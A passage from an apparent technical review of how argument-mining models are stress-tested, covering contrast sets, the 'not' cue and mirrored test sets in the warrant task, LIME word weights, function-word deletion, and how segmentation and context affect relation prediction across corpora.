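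The token-level models' higher accuracy may partly reflect a bias towards predicting "argument". In five of the six columns every sentence is an argument, so this bias would raise accuracy. Token-level models may well have it, because a single word labelled as part of an argument is enough to make the whole sentence an argument. Only the T1 "after" set consists of non-arguments, and there the lead over the sentence-level model shrinks to between 2.4 and 4.8 points, with standard deviations of 2.4 to 5.3. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the sentence-level model may be better on sentences with no argument.

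T2 is the weakest of the three tests. With 100 sentences and an accuracy of 76%, sampling error alone is about 4 points. The plain token-level model gained 7 points, which Kamp and colleagues did not expect. They suggest that "and besides," often falls inside argument spans in the training data, so the model may treat the connector as a sign of an argument. The content and length of the added sentences could also have helped. One calls something "a great service for parents", which a model could read as a reason to support uniforms, and a longer text gives the token-level model more words in which to find an argument.

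T1 is the only one of the three that a model would fail by ignoring the edit. Its averages leave out the most useful number, the share of pairs that a model gets right both before and after the edit. That share is at most the lower of the two scores and at least their sum minus 100%, which puts it between 71% and 83% for the plain token-level model and between 64% and 81% for the sentence-level model. These ranges overlap too much for T1 to show which kind of model follows the argument better.

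### Correlations instead of edits

The remaining three tests do not change the text. Kamp and colleagues took test sentences that contain both an argument and other material, and checked whether a property of the sentence predicts the model's errors. T4 uses the similarity to the closest training sentence, when that training sentence has the same label. T5 uses the similarity to the closest training sentence with the opposite label. T6 uses the share of the sentence's words that belong to an argument.

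They measured the link with the point-biserial correlation, which relates a yes-or-no variable to a continuous one:

r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the average of the property over sentences the model classified correctly, M₀ is the average over sentences it misclassified, s is the standard deviation of the property over all sentences, and p is the share of sentences classified correctly.

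| Model | T4 | T5 | T6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level | −0.068 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| Token-level, extra layer | −0.031 | 0.013 | 0.046 |
| Sentence-level | −0.014 | −0.037 | 0.042 |

All nine values are close to zero. If a model is right on 70% of the sentences, an r of 0.042 means the sentences it gets right and those it gets wrong differ on average by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Kamp and colleagues expected stronger correlations for the sentence-level model but did not find them.

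This is only weak evidence that similarity to the training data doesn't matter. They represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors, which ignores word order, and used only the closest training sentence. They suggest trying a better representation and counting the similar training sentences. A correlation can also miss an effect that rises and then falls. For T6, accuracy might be low both when an argument is surrounded by a lot of other text and when it stands almost alone, as the losses on T3 might suggest, and r could still be close to zero.

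### Writing paired test items by hand

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, describe a method in which experts make small changes by hand to items from an existing test set so that the correct label changes. The experts do this without looking at any model's answers. One example pairs the question of whether uniforms should be worn by pupils with an argument against it, that uniforms emphasize the social divisions they are supposed to eliminate. Changing "worn" to "banned" in the question makes the same statement an argument for the ban.

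The following table does something similar for argument classification, with invented sentences.

| Version | Topic | Sentence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | school uniforms | Uniforms should be compulsory because they spare poorer pupils the daily comparison of clothes. | supporting |
| Reworded | school uniforms | Uniforms should be compulsory because they save poorer children the daily comparison of clothes. | supporting |
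| Reason removed | school uniforms | Uniforms should be compulsory because they simply should be. | no argument |
| Topic reversed | banning school uniforms | the original sentence | opposing |
| Topic replaced | minimum wage | the original sentence | no argument |

The version without a reason keeps the word "because", so a model that relies on that word will fail. A tester could also negate a premise, as an earlier study of argument reasoning did. A set of such items can be built as follows:

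1. Write down the definition of an argument that the test will use, ideally the guidelines of the corpus the model learned from, and list the kinds of edit.
2. Draw the originals at random from the test set, across topics and labels. Include non-arguments and add a reason to them, because otherwise every edit leads to "no argument" and a model with a bias towards that label looks good.
3. For each original, have one person write a label-changing edit and a label-preserving edit that alters about as many words. The second edit shows whether the model reacts to the change in meaning or to any change at all. If no sensible edit exists, skip the sentence.
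4. Give all versions in random order to two other people, who label them independently under the written guidelines without seeing the originals or the intended labels.
5. Calculate their agreement, let them discuss the differences, and drop the items that remain in dispute. Report how many edits failed to have the intended label.
6. Run the model and count a pair as correct only if both predictions are correct. Report the result separately for each kind of edit and each direction of change, over several training runs.

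Gardner and colleagues call the measure in step 6 contrast consistency. A model that ignores the edit scores zero on label-changing pairs, however accurate it is on the originals. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who built a corpus write the edits, since they know best what its labels are supposed to capture. For the UKP corpus, Stab and colleagues had two trained researchers label 1,600 sentences independently. The researchers agreed on 86% of them, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.72, and resolved the rest by discussion. Edited sentences may produce more disagreement, because the edits deliberately put them close to the line between two labels.

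If a model gets 70% of the pairs right, the margin of error at the 95% level is about 9 points either way with 100 pairs and 5 points with 320. Gardner and colleagues estimate that one person can produce 1,000 edited items in about a week for many common datasets, so a small team could make two edits to each of 320 originals.

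## Finding the cues a model relies on

If a model still labels a sentence as an argument after someone deletes the reason, it must be relying on some other feature of the sentence. That feature is often a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but isn't part of what makes a text an argument. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, traces many shortcuts to accidental patterns that annotators leave in the data. It also lists tasks on which models do well without the part of the input that a person would need.

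A cue can exist in the data without the model using it. Even if a second model trained only on the cue scores as well as the original, the original may rely on other features. The most direct evidence comes from changing the cue and checking whether the predictions change.

### Counting how often a word gives away the answer

The best-known shortcut in this field was found in a task about warrants. A warrant is the usually unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. For example, "It is raining" is a reason to take an umbrella only if getting wet is bad. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced 1,970 training and test items, each with a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants. One warrant makes the reason support the claim, and the other makes it support the opposite claim. Guessing scores 50%, people without special training average 79.8%, and people trained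 in reasoning average 90.9%.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on the 1,210 training items. The best of 20 runs scored 77% on the test set, three points below untrained people. The median was 71.2%, and five runs failed to learn anything. Niven and Kao were suspicious of the high score because the items require knowledge of the world, such as what a search engine is, that nobody had given the model.

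They looked for words that give away the answer, using three quantities for each word k:

- applicability α: the number of items in which k occurs in one of the two warrants but not the other
- productivity π: the share of those items in which the warrant containing k is the correct one
- coverage ξ: α divided by the total number of items

One item has the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. The word "not" occurs only in the correct warrant, so the cue applies to this item and points to the right answer.

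This probably happens so often because of how annotators wrote the warrants. According to Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020), in *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, the annotators wrote the wrong warrant first and then changed it as little as possible to get the correct one. Adding "not" is an easy way to do that.

A model that picks the warrant with the cue word, and guesses whenever the cue doesn't apply, has an expected accuracy of

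1/2 + ξ(π − 1/2).

The table applies this to Niven and Kao's figures for "not".

| Part of the data | Items | Productivity of "not" (%) | Coverage of "not" (%) | Accuracy of the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,210 | 65 | 66 | 59.9 |
| Validation | 316 | 62 | 44 | 55.3 |
| Test | 444 | 52 | 77 | 51.5 |
| All | 1,970 | 61 | 64 | 57.0 |

The rule works on the training items but is almost useless on the test items, so "not" alone can't explain a test score of 71% or 77%. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", and strong ones in pairs such as "will not" and "cannot". They also report that BERT relied less on "not" than two simpler networks did, apparently because it had learned when to ignore the word.

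### Training on part of the input

Counting single words and word pairs misses subtler patterns, so Niven and Kao also trained BERT on incomplete items. When the claim and the reason are removed, the model has no argument to fit a warrant to, so any score above 50% must come from the warrants themselves.

| What BERT received | Median accuracy (%) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2 | 77.0 |
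| Warrants only | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4 | 75.0 |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3 | 73.2 |

Niven and Kao add up gains from their best runs. Warrants alone reach 71%, adding the reason gains four points, and adding the claim gains two, for a total of 77%. They conclude that cues account for the whole score. The sum is weak evidence because the gains come from separate experiments and each figure is the best of 20 runs. In the medians, adding the reason or the claim lowers the score. The first two rows are more convincing, since the median score of a model given only the warrants is within four points of that of a model given the full argument.

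A model could also choose the right warrant from the content of the warrants alone. Other search engines don't redirect to Google, so a model that prefers the more believable statement would get this item right. That would still be a shortcut, because the model would be ignoring the argument, but counting words would not reveal it.

### Mirroring the test set

These cues can be removed from the test because, by design, the wrong warrant supports the opposite claim. Negating the claim therefore makes that warrant the correct one. The table shows this for the Google item, in slightly simplified wording.

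| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Reason (unchanged) | Users are free to avoid Google | Users are free to avoid Google |
| Correct warrant | Other search engines do not send users to Google | All other search engines send users to Google |
| Wrong warrant | All other search engines send users to Google | Other search engines do not send users to Google |

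Niven and Kao added a mirrored copy of every item to the validation and test sets. Each warrant is correct once and wrong once, so every cue found only in the warrants has a productivity of 50%. A model that ignores the claim picks the same warrant both times and gets one of the two items right.

On the mirrored test set, BERT's median accuracy fell from 71.2% to 50.5%, and its best run fell from 77% to 53.3%. The models trained without the claim also scored 50%, but that was almost unavoidable. The full model's result is more informative because that model received the claim as input and could have used it.

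Niven and Kao report only the combined score for the original and mirrored items. If the median model still got 71.2% of the original items right, it got about 30% of the mirrored ones right, close to the 28.8% that a model that never changed its choice would get. BERT therefore seems to have kept its choice almost every time the claim was reversed, which is evidence that it was using the warrants and ignoring their relation to the claim.

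Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That holds for the models they trained, but many answers in the training data could be found from the warrants alone. The heading of their results table mentions adversarial training data, but according to the text they trained on the original items plus copies with the two warrants swapped. When they trained on items with negated claims, BERT scored above chance. They attribute this to further cues in combinations of claims and warrants, and leave the details to a later paper.

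Rodrigues and colleagues then reran six systems from a 2018 competition on the task, most of them older types of network.

| System | Accuracy on the original test set (%) | Accuracy on the mirrored test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GIST | 71.4 | 50.0 |
| BLCU NLP | 64.2 | 46.6 |
| NLITrans | 62.3 | 55.5 |
| ECNU | 58.3 | 49.8 |
| SNU IDS | 54.3 | 50.3 |
| TakeLab | 54.1 | 52.3 |

NLITrans scored 55.5%, so their summary of the new scores as below the random baseline is not quite right. With 888 test items, guessing has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so NLITrans's score is unlikely to be luck. Their version of the training set also includes mirrored items, so the system may have learned the combined cues that Niven and Kao describe. The competition's organizers had known about the negation cue and proposed a fix, but didn't apply it.

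Cues are harder to balance in argument classification. Reversing the topic swaps the labels "supporting" and "opposing" but leaves non-arguments as non-arguments. A test set with both versions of each topic would balance cues such as "uncomfortable", which a model may treat as a sign of opposition whether the topic is for or against uniforms. It would not balance words that separate arguments from other sentences.

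A tester can find cues by calculating what share of the sentences containing a given word are arguments. In the UKP corpus, 44% of sentences are arguments, so a word is a useful cue if its share is clearly higher or lower than 44%.

### Weighing each word

*Spurious Correlations in Cross-Topic Argument Mining* (Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and Søgaard, 2021) examines which words a trained classifier responds to. The researchers ran the usual cross-topic test on UKP with the smaller BERT, giving it only the sentence and not the topic. The model still reached a macro F1 of 0.642, slightly above the 0.633 that Reimers and colleagues got from the larger BERT with the topic.

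They used a tool called LIME, which approximates the model around one sentence with a simple linear formula. It works roughly like this:

1. Make several hundred variants of the sentence (500 in this study) by leaving out random words.
2. Record the model's probability for each label on each variant.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts those probabilities from which words are present, giving more importance to the variants closest to the original.
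4. Read off the coefficient of each word as its weight.

If the probability of "argument" falls sharply whenever "guns" is missing and hardly moves when "if" is missing, "guns" gets a large weight and "if" a small one. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues note that the tool assumes words contribute independently, and that its weights vary from run to run and with its settings. They argue that adding up weights over hundreds of sentences limits the problem. This should remove much of the random variation, but it won't correct an error that goes in the same direction every time.

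For each held-out topic, three annotators sorted the 20 words with the largest total weight into four groups. Argument words, such as "if" and "that", are likely to appear in arguments on any subject. Topic words, such as "reactors", are specific to one subject. Stance words, such as "uncomfortable", express an opinion. The fourth group held the rest, mostly words like "the" and "is".

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues report that 62.5% of the top words are topic words, but the share in their printed lists is 35%. Of the about 150 words listed, 53 are topic words, 32 are stance words and 19 are argument words. The 62.5% may be the share of topics for which topic words are the largest group, which is five of eight. Their broader point still holds, since topic words outnumber argument words by almost three to one.

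On average, nouns, verbs and adjectives also received about 1.4 times the weight expected from their share of the sentence. Argument words did have some effect, since their weights were significantly higher for the two argument labels than for "no argument".

It is harder to say whether the topic words are shortcuts. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues call a word's link with a label spurious if the word can't be expected to determine the label. By that standard "pupils" is spurious, because mentioning pupils doesn't make a sentence an argument. But a person needs "pupils" to understand "uniforms spare poorer pupils the daily comparison of clothes", and would be less sure of the label without it. LIME gives weight to a word whether the model uses it as a shortcut or to understand the sentence.

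The models also can't have learned most of these words directly as cues, because LIME was run on sentences about the held-out topic, and a word like "reactors" must be rare in training sentences about abortion or school uniforms. The models probably respond to the word's resemblance to other words, or treat dense subject vocabulary in general as a sign of an argument.

### Nineteen examples from a textbook exercise

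Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues tested whether the models recognize arguments on ordinary subjects, using 19 short texts from exercises for a university course on critical thinking. Their best model, which had extra training on three other corpora, misclassified seven. Six were arguments that it missed, mostly on everyday topics or in informative language. The seventh was a question about guns that it labelled as an argument, with a large weight on the word "guns".

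Fourteen of the 19 texts are arguments, so a model that always answered "argument" would have made only five mistakes. The sample is too small to show more than that the model did badly. The exercises also define an argument as a conclusion with premises, while the UKP guidelines require support for or opposition to a given topic, so some of the arguments the model missed might not count under the rules it learned.

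### Taking away the subject vocabulary

Training another model without topic words is a stronger test of whether the model depends on them. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues replaced every noun, verb and adjective with a marker for an unknown word. This left closed-class words, also called function words, such as pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions. In a second version, they also kept 67 nouns, verbs and adjectives that occur in all eight UKP topics, including "cause", "argument", "found" and "believe".

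The restricted models scored much lower than the full model on unseen UKP topics. The average macro F1 was 0.481 with function words only and 0.501 with the 67 shared words, against 0.642 for the full model. The exception is abortion, where the full model scored 0.473 and the function-word model 0.472. The nouns, verbs and adjectives in the sentences about abortion apparently did not help a model trained on the other seven topics, whereas on cloning they raised the score by 22 points.

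The ranking changed on corpora less similar to UKP. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues merged the two argument labels into one, then tested the models on IBM's Wikipedia sentences and on VacC, a corpus of online texts about vaccination.

| Model | UKP, unseen topics (three labels) | IBM (two labels) | VacC (two labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 0.642 | 0.656 | 0.504 |
| Function words and 67 shared words | 0.501 | 0.670 | 0.569 |
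| Full vocabulary, trained on all the corpora | not comparable | 0.813 | 0.856 |

On VacC, a model without access to most nouns does better than one that has them. The gain on IBM is only 1.4 points on about 750 test sentences, and may be due to chance.

Both models also do poorly on VacC. About a fifth of its sentences are claims, so flipping a coin for each sentence would give a macro F1 of about 0.45. VacC counts an opinionated statement about vaccination as a claim even without evidence, so part of the gap to 0.856 comes from conflicting definitions of a claim, which no choice of vocabulary can fix. Subject vocabulary from UKP seems not to help on VacC and probably lowers performance.

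Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues recommend testing on more distant topics, or reporting the worst score over all pairs of training and test topics. The usual average overstates how robust a model is to new topics. In their results, the full model scores between 0.473 and 0.715 on the eight UKP topics, and they suspect that the high scores come from vocabulary that a few related topics share. Only one word, "cost", is among the 200 most heavily weighted words for as many as four topics.

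### Deleting the function words instead

In 2025, Feger and colleagues deleted function words, discourse markers such as "therefore", and punctuation from the sentences of all 17 datasets in their transfer experiment, which removed about half of the words. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" becomes "increase routes people transport easily". They reasoned that the deleted words connect the parts of an argument, so a model that has learned what an argument is should perform worse without them.

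The table gives mean macro F1. The columns for one training set average over the whole transfer matrix, including the 17 in-dataset scores.

| Model | One training set, full text | One training set, words deleted | 16 training sets, full text | 16 training sets, words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
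| DistilBERT | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

With one training set, only WRAP, the model with extra pre-training on arguments, got significantly worse. Its lead over the other models disappeared, so its gains from that pre-training seem to depend on the deleted words. Feger and colleagues conclude that the performance of the other three models does not come from learning how arguments are built.

The scores in the first two columns can't support that conclusion by themselves, because a model that barely beats guessing can't lose much, whatever it relies on. Guessing gives 0.5 on these balanced two-label tests. BERT scored only 0.08 above that before the deletion and lost 0.02. Even 0.08 overstates its margin on transfers between datasets, because the averages include 17 easier tests within one dataset. After the deletion, BERT averaged 0.71 on those 17 tests, which leaves about 0.55 for the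 272 transfers.

The scores within each dataset are better evidence because they start high. The table compares the best of the four models before the deletion with the best after it.

| Dataset | Full text | Words deleted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKP | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| AbstRCT | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| AFS | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Persuasive Essays | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| VacC | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
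| TACO | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| AEC | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

The average loss over all 17 datasets is 0.07, or 0.05 without AEC. Each test set has 340 sentences, so a loss of 0.01 or 0.02 is well within the margin of error. On UKP, half of the words in a sentence are almost irrelevant to the best score.

AEC serves as a check on the method. Five markers decide its labels, and the deletion removes most of them. This should cause a large loss on AEC, and it does. The small losses elsewhere are therefore unlikely to come from the deletion removing too little.

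### Did the models learn from stripped text?

Feger and colleagues don't say in the paper whether they also deleted the words from the training sentences, though their published code should show whether they did. The AEC scores suggest that they did. A model trained on full AEC sentences would rely on the markers, and because the stripped test sentences contain almost none, it would label nearly everything "no argument". On a balanced test set this gives a macro F1 of about 0.33. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.59, which looks more like the result of training on the remaining words.

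If the training text was stripped, the experiment shows how much the remaining words reveal about the labels, but not that the original models used those words. Niven and Kao's warrant-only models likewise didn't show that the full model relied on cues in the warrants, but their mirrored test set did.

A sentence can contain the same information twice, for example in "because" and in "causes". A model trained on full text might use the first, while one trained on stripped text might use the second, and both would score the same. Sentence length is another cue that partly remains after the deletion, since argument sentences in these datasets average 24 words and other sentences average 20.

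To learn what the original model uses, a tester can train on full text and delete certain words, such as function words, only from the test sentences. The model may then fail just because it has never seen such fragments. For comparison, the tester can delete the same number of randomly chosen words from another copy of the test set. If deleting the function words lowers performance no more than deleting random words, the model probably isn't relying on function words in particular.

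### Whether the two word experiments conflict

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found that function words and a few common words are enough to match or beat a full model on distant datasets. Feger and colleagues found that three of four models transfer about as well without function words. These results seem to conflict on how useful function words are.

Both results would follow if function words carry a weak signal that transfers, while subject vocabulary carries a strong one that doesn't. A model trained on full sentences would then learn mainly from subject vocabulary, so deleting function words would lower its score only slightly. A model without access to subject vocabulary would have to rely on function words, which would lower its score on UKP and raise it on VacC. This explanation also fits the overlap between the vocabularies of Feger's datasets, which is more than 73% for function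 words and discourse markers but 7 to 36% for whole vocabularies.

Other figures fit less well with the idea that function words carry most of what transfers. A varied training set should favour signals that hold across datasets, so if the idea were right, training on 16 datasets at once should help much less after function words are deleted. For BERT, the mixed training set raised the average by 0.06 with full text and by 0.05 with function words deleted. For WRAP, the gains were 0.05 and 0.06. Only RoBERTa's gain clearly shrank, from 0.08 to 0.05. Much of what the models gain from mixed data must therefore come from the remaining words.

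The 67 shared words may explain part of this. Words such as "cause", "found" and "argument" are in the vocabulary of Thorn Jakobsen's restricted model, and most of them probably survive Feger's deletion too, so they could help both models transfer. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues give no IBM or VacC scores for the model with function words alone, so we can't tell from their results how much of the transfer comes from the shared words and how much from the function words.

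The missing experiment would repeat Feger's matrix with the opposite deletion, training and testing models on function words only. If the explanation is right, scores within a dataset should fall sharply, while transfer scores should at least equal the roughly 0.55 that BERT gets from the words left after Feger's deletion. A third version with function words plus common verbs and nouns would show what the shared vocabulary adds.

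Word class is a poor test of whether a cue is a shortcut. "Not" is a function word, and it was a spurious cue to the answers in the warrant task. Most markers in AEC are also function words, and a model that learns them transfers badly.

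## Testing segmentation and the links between statements

In almost all the tests so far, the model receives a ready-made sentence and returns a label. A system that maps a whole essay or debate also has to segment the text, finding where each argumentative statement (an argument unit) begins and ends, and then predict which units support or attack each other. The system can only get a relation right if it has found both units, so segmentation errors carry over into the relations.

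### How an early error spreads

The school uniforms example has three units (the claim and the clauses about clothes and money) and two relations (one support and one attack). Suppose the system merges the two clauses into one 16-word unit and labels it as support for the claim.

Whether the merged unit counts as correct depends on the matching rule. In one of their measures, Trautmann and colleagues count a predicted span as correct if the words it shares with an annotated span make up more than half of the longer of the two. The merged unit shares nine of its 16 words with the clause about clothes, so it matches that clause. It shares only six with the clause about money, so that clause counts as missed.

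| Segmentation | Units found | Relations found |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Clauses merged, over half of the words must match | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Clauses merged, all words must match | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

One missed boundary causes at least half of the relations to be lost. The lenient rule also hides part of this loss, because it counts a unit that argues both for and against as a supporting reason.

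Suppose that, in a longer text, the system finds a share r of the units and a share q of the relations between the units it has found. If it misses units at random, it finds about r²q of all relations. With r = 0.8 and q = 0.7, this is 45%. If r falls to 0.6 on a new genre, it is 25%, although the relation model is as good as before. Misses are rarely random, though, and some lose more relations than others. If four reasons support one claim, missing the claim loses all four relations, while missing a reason loses only one.

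Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, tested segmentation and linking on QT30, a corpus of debates from the BBC programme *Question Time*. Their fine-tuned pipeline found 35% of the units and 6% of the relations. At that rate it would have both units for about 12% of the relations (0.35²), so it probably missed around half of the relations even where it had both units. Their best systems had difficulty deciding which units belong together, but when they paired the right units, they nearly always recognized support and did well on attack.

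Error counts that cover only wrongly labelled relations can be misleading. *End-to-End Argument Mining through Autoregressive Argumentative Structure Prediction* (2025) reports that relation-labelling errors stay below 1% on three datasets, and presents this as evidence that its system recognizes relations well. But its seven error types include missed units but not missed relations.

### Finding units in other genres

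The main test of segmentation across genres predates BERT. *Unit Segmentation of Argumentative Texts* (Ajjour, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used 402 student essays, 300 newspaper editorials and 340 web texts, mostly comments, forum posts and blogs. Its models label each word as the first word of a unit, a later word of a unit, or outside any unit. The table shows the macro F1 over these labels, in percent, for the best network, which uses the whole text.

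| Trained on | Tested on essays | Tested on editorials | Tested on web texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 88.5 | 60.7 | 39.8 |
| Editorials | 57.1 | 84.1 | 36.6 |
| Web texts | 37.0 | 20.9 | 54.5 |

The network trained on web texts does worse on editorials than a rule that labels every word as part of a unit but not its first word. That rule would score about 31.

Much of the loss probably occurs because the corpora define a unit differently. The annotators of the editorials started from text that had been automatically split into clauses, while a unit in the web texts can be any span, even several sentences. A new unit begins about every 20 words in the editorials, every 23 in the essays and every 73 in the web texts. A segmenter that kept to the editorial rate would mark about 800 beginnings in the web test set, which has 224, so at most 28% of those it marked could be right. Ajjour and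 colleagues also conclude that the corpora don't share one notion of a unit.

The best model within a genre was not always the best across genres. When trained on essays and tested on editorials, a simpler model that considers only a few neighbouring words scored 69.8, nine points more than the network. When trained on web texts and tested on editorials, the network scored 38.1 if it received only the positions of sentence, clause and phrase boundaries, and 20.9 if it also received the words and other features. Sentence structure seems to carry over to new genres better than vocabulary does.

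### Missing sentence boundaries

Segmenters often rely on sentence boundaries, which may be missing from transcripts and informal writing. To test models without these boundaries, Trautmann and colleagues joined all the AURC-8 sentences on a topic into one long text and moved a 45-word window over it, one word at a time. Most windows contain pieces of several sentences. The table compares their best token-level model with their best sentence-level model, which gives every word the label of the whole input. Segment F1 uses the matching rule described above.

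| Topics | Measure | Token-level, boundaries given | Token-level, no boundaries | Sentence-level, boundaries given | Sentence-level, no boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Token F1 | 0.696 | 0.642 | 0.627 | 0.510 |
| Known | Segment F1 | 0.724 | 0.592 | 0.567 | 0.235 |
| Known | Sentence F1 | 0.711 | 0.504 | 0.715 | 0.509 |
| New | Token F1 | 0.620 | 0.562 | 0.544 | 0.452 |
| New | Segment F1 | 0.649 | 0.538 | 0.473 | 0.154 |
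| New | Sentence F1 | 0.610 | 0.449 | 0.602 | 0.473 |

Trautmann and colleagues conclude that token-level models are robust to errors in sentence boundaries. The token and segment scores support this, since the token-level model loses much less on both than the sentence-level model. The sentence scores don't, because both models lose about 0.21 on known topics, and on new topics the sentence-level model loses less and ends up slightly ahead. The conclusion therefore holds for systems that extract spans, but not for systems that label sentences.

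The test also differs from real text without boundaries because the joined sentences come from many different web pages. Neighbouring sentences therefore rarely continue the same thought, whereas in a speech they often would. Trautmann and colleagues also don't mention deleting full stops or capital letters, which the models could have used to find the boundaries. Kamp and colleagues consider missing boundaries rarer in practice than the edits in their own tests, which is probably true of edited prose but not of transcripts.

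### Relations predicted from the surrounding text

Once the units are known, a model can predict the relation between two statements from their meaning or from the text around them. In "Uniforms are fair. However, they are expensive", the word "However" signals an attack before the reader reaches the second statement.

In *Dissecting Content and Context in Argumentative Relation Analysis*, Opitz and Frank (2019) measured how well a model performs without seeing the statements. They rebuilt a system that was competitive at the time, a support vector machine with hand-designed features, and trained three versions of it on the 402 student essays. One version used features of the statements alone, one used features of the surrounding text alone, and one used both. The annotated units in this corpus usually leave out introductory words such as "therefore", so it is easy to separate a statement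 from its surroundings. The table gives macro F1 in percent for three forms of the task.

| Task | Always the most common label | Statements only | Surrounding text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or attack, given only the statement that does the supporting or attacking | 47.8 | 57.3 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Support or attack, given two related statements | 47.8 | 56.3 | 70.8 | 68.5 |
| Support, attack or no relation, given any two statements | 24.8 | 43.4 | 59.3 | 56.1 |

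(The 24.8 follows from an F1 of 74.5 on unrelated pairs and zero on the other two labels.)

In the first task, the full model scores 21.5 points higher than always predicting the most common label, and the model without the statements scores 19.2 points higher. In the other two tasks, the model without the statements beats the full model. Opitz and Frank suggest that it was less likely to overfit because it had fewer features.

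Discourse markers like "however" don't account for all of this, because the surrounding-text version also used the unit's position in the paragraph and the words, syntax and sentiment of the text around it. Essay writers tend to put claims and reasons in predictable places, so position alone could be informative. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of position from that of discourse markers.

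### Why this breaks across documents

A discourse marker relates a statement to its neighbours in the same document. Opitz and Frank give the example of two statements on legalizing marijuana. The first says that legalization can increase use by teenagers, and the second that it allows the government to set age restrictions on buyers. The second attacks the first, so a writer who puts them side by side might begin the second with "However". In another document, the statement about age restrictions might follow a different reason for legalization and begin with "Moreover". If a system pairs that statement with the one about teenagers, "Moreover" doesn't describe the relation between them, but a model trained on essays may still predict support because of it.

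Opitz and Frank simulated this with two altered test sets, one in which they randomly swapped the text surrounding the test items and one in which they deleted it. On both, the models that used surrounding text scored below the model trained on statements alone, by more than 50 F1 points for some labels. The statement-only model's scores stayed the same because the edits didn't change its input.

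Random exchange is the more convincing test because it keeps the input looking normal, while deletion may hurt a model just by making the input unfamiliar. Opitz and Frank concede that both setups are artificial and leave testing on real pairs from different documents to later work.

Opitz and Frank call the statement-only model more robust, and it is more stable, but its F1 for attack is only 9.9% when it has to choose between support, attack and no relation. Its 2019 features, mainly word indicators and sums of word vectors, capture little of what a statement means, so a newer model limited to the statements might do much better. They recommend testing any relation model on two versions of the essays, one with only the statements and one with only their surroundings.

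### Relation models on other debates

Ruiz-Dolz, Alemany and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer-Based Models for Automatic Identification of Argument Relations*, trained BERT-type models to label the relation between two statements as inference (one supports the other), conflict, rephrase or no relation. They gave the models only the two statements, without the surrounding text. They trained the models on US2016, which contains television debates from the 2016 US election and Reddit discussions about them, and tested them on five broadcasts of *Moral Maze*, a BBC discussion programme.

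The best model, RoBERTa-large, had a macro F1 of 0.70 on held-out US2016 pairs and 0.61 on *Moral Maze*. The larger BERT fell from 0.66 to 0.57, and the small DistilBERT from 0.55 to 0.42. Both corpora follow the same annotation guidelines, so different definitions are less likely to explain the loss here than in the comparisons between sentence datasets. The scores for single broadcasts, from 0.53 to 0.59 for RoBERTa-large, are less reliable. For example, the broadcast on banking has only three rephrase pairs, but a quarter of its macro F1 depends on them.

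The pairs with no relation probably make the task too easy. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues created them by combining statements with no annotated relation, until these pairs made up 65% of the data. Many of them may be about different subjects, whereas the hard cases in a real debate are neighbouring statements on the same subject.

Unrelated pairs are also more common in practice, which lowers precision just as rare arguments do in sentence classification. The QT30 test conversations average 9.3 units and six relations, so at least 84% of possible pairs are unrelated. A model that finds 70% of the relations and wrongly links 15% of unrelated pairs would have 72% precision if 65% of pairs were unrelated, but 46% if 84% were.

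Leaving out the surrounding text also causes errors. Of the inference pairs that RoBERTa-large misclassified, it labelled 70% as unrelated. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues found that many of these errors came from missing context. One pair is "I think it's not going to help change the culture" and "In banking we've a totally different situation". Nobody could tell that they are related without knowing what "it" refers to. Surrounding text thus helps a model understand a statement, but the model can also use it as a shortcut. Opitz and Frank, and Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, propose replacing pronouns with what they refer to, which would keep some of the benefit without the markers.

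The fine-tuned pipeline of Bhargava and colleagues also had to find the units itself. Trained on QT30, it found 6% of the relations there, 4% in Reddit discussions and 8% in conversations from a collaborative mystery game. These scores are too low to show whether it transfers. Prompted models in the same study found up to 24% on QT30. In the error analysis, most of the relations the systems predicted were between immediate neighbours. This matters less on QT30, where only about 7% of relations connect units at least three sentences apart, than in the other two corpora, where about a quarter do.

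There appears to be no published test of segmentation or relation prediction on debates transcribed by speech recognition software. Trautmann and colleagues suggest that token-level models would suit continuous speech, but did not try them on it. A tester could start with a debate that has both a recording and an annotated human transcript, and run the system on three versions:

1. the human transcript
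2. the human transcript without punctuation and capital letters
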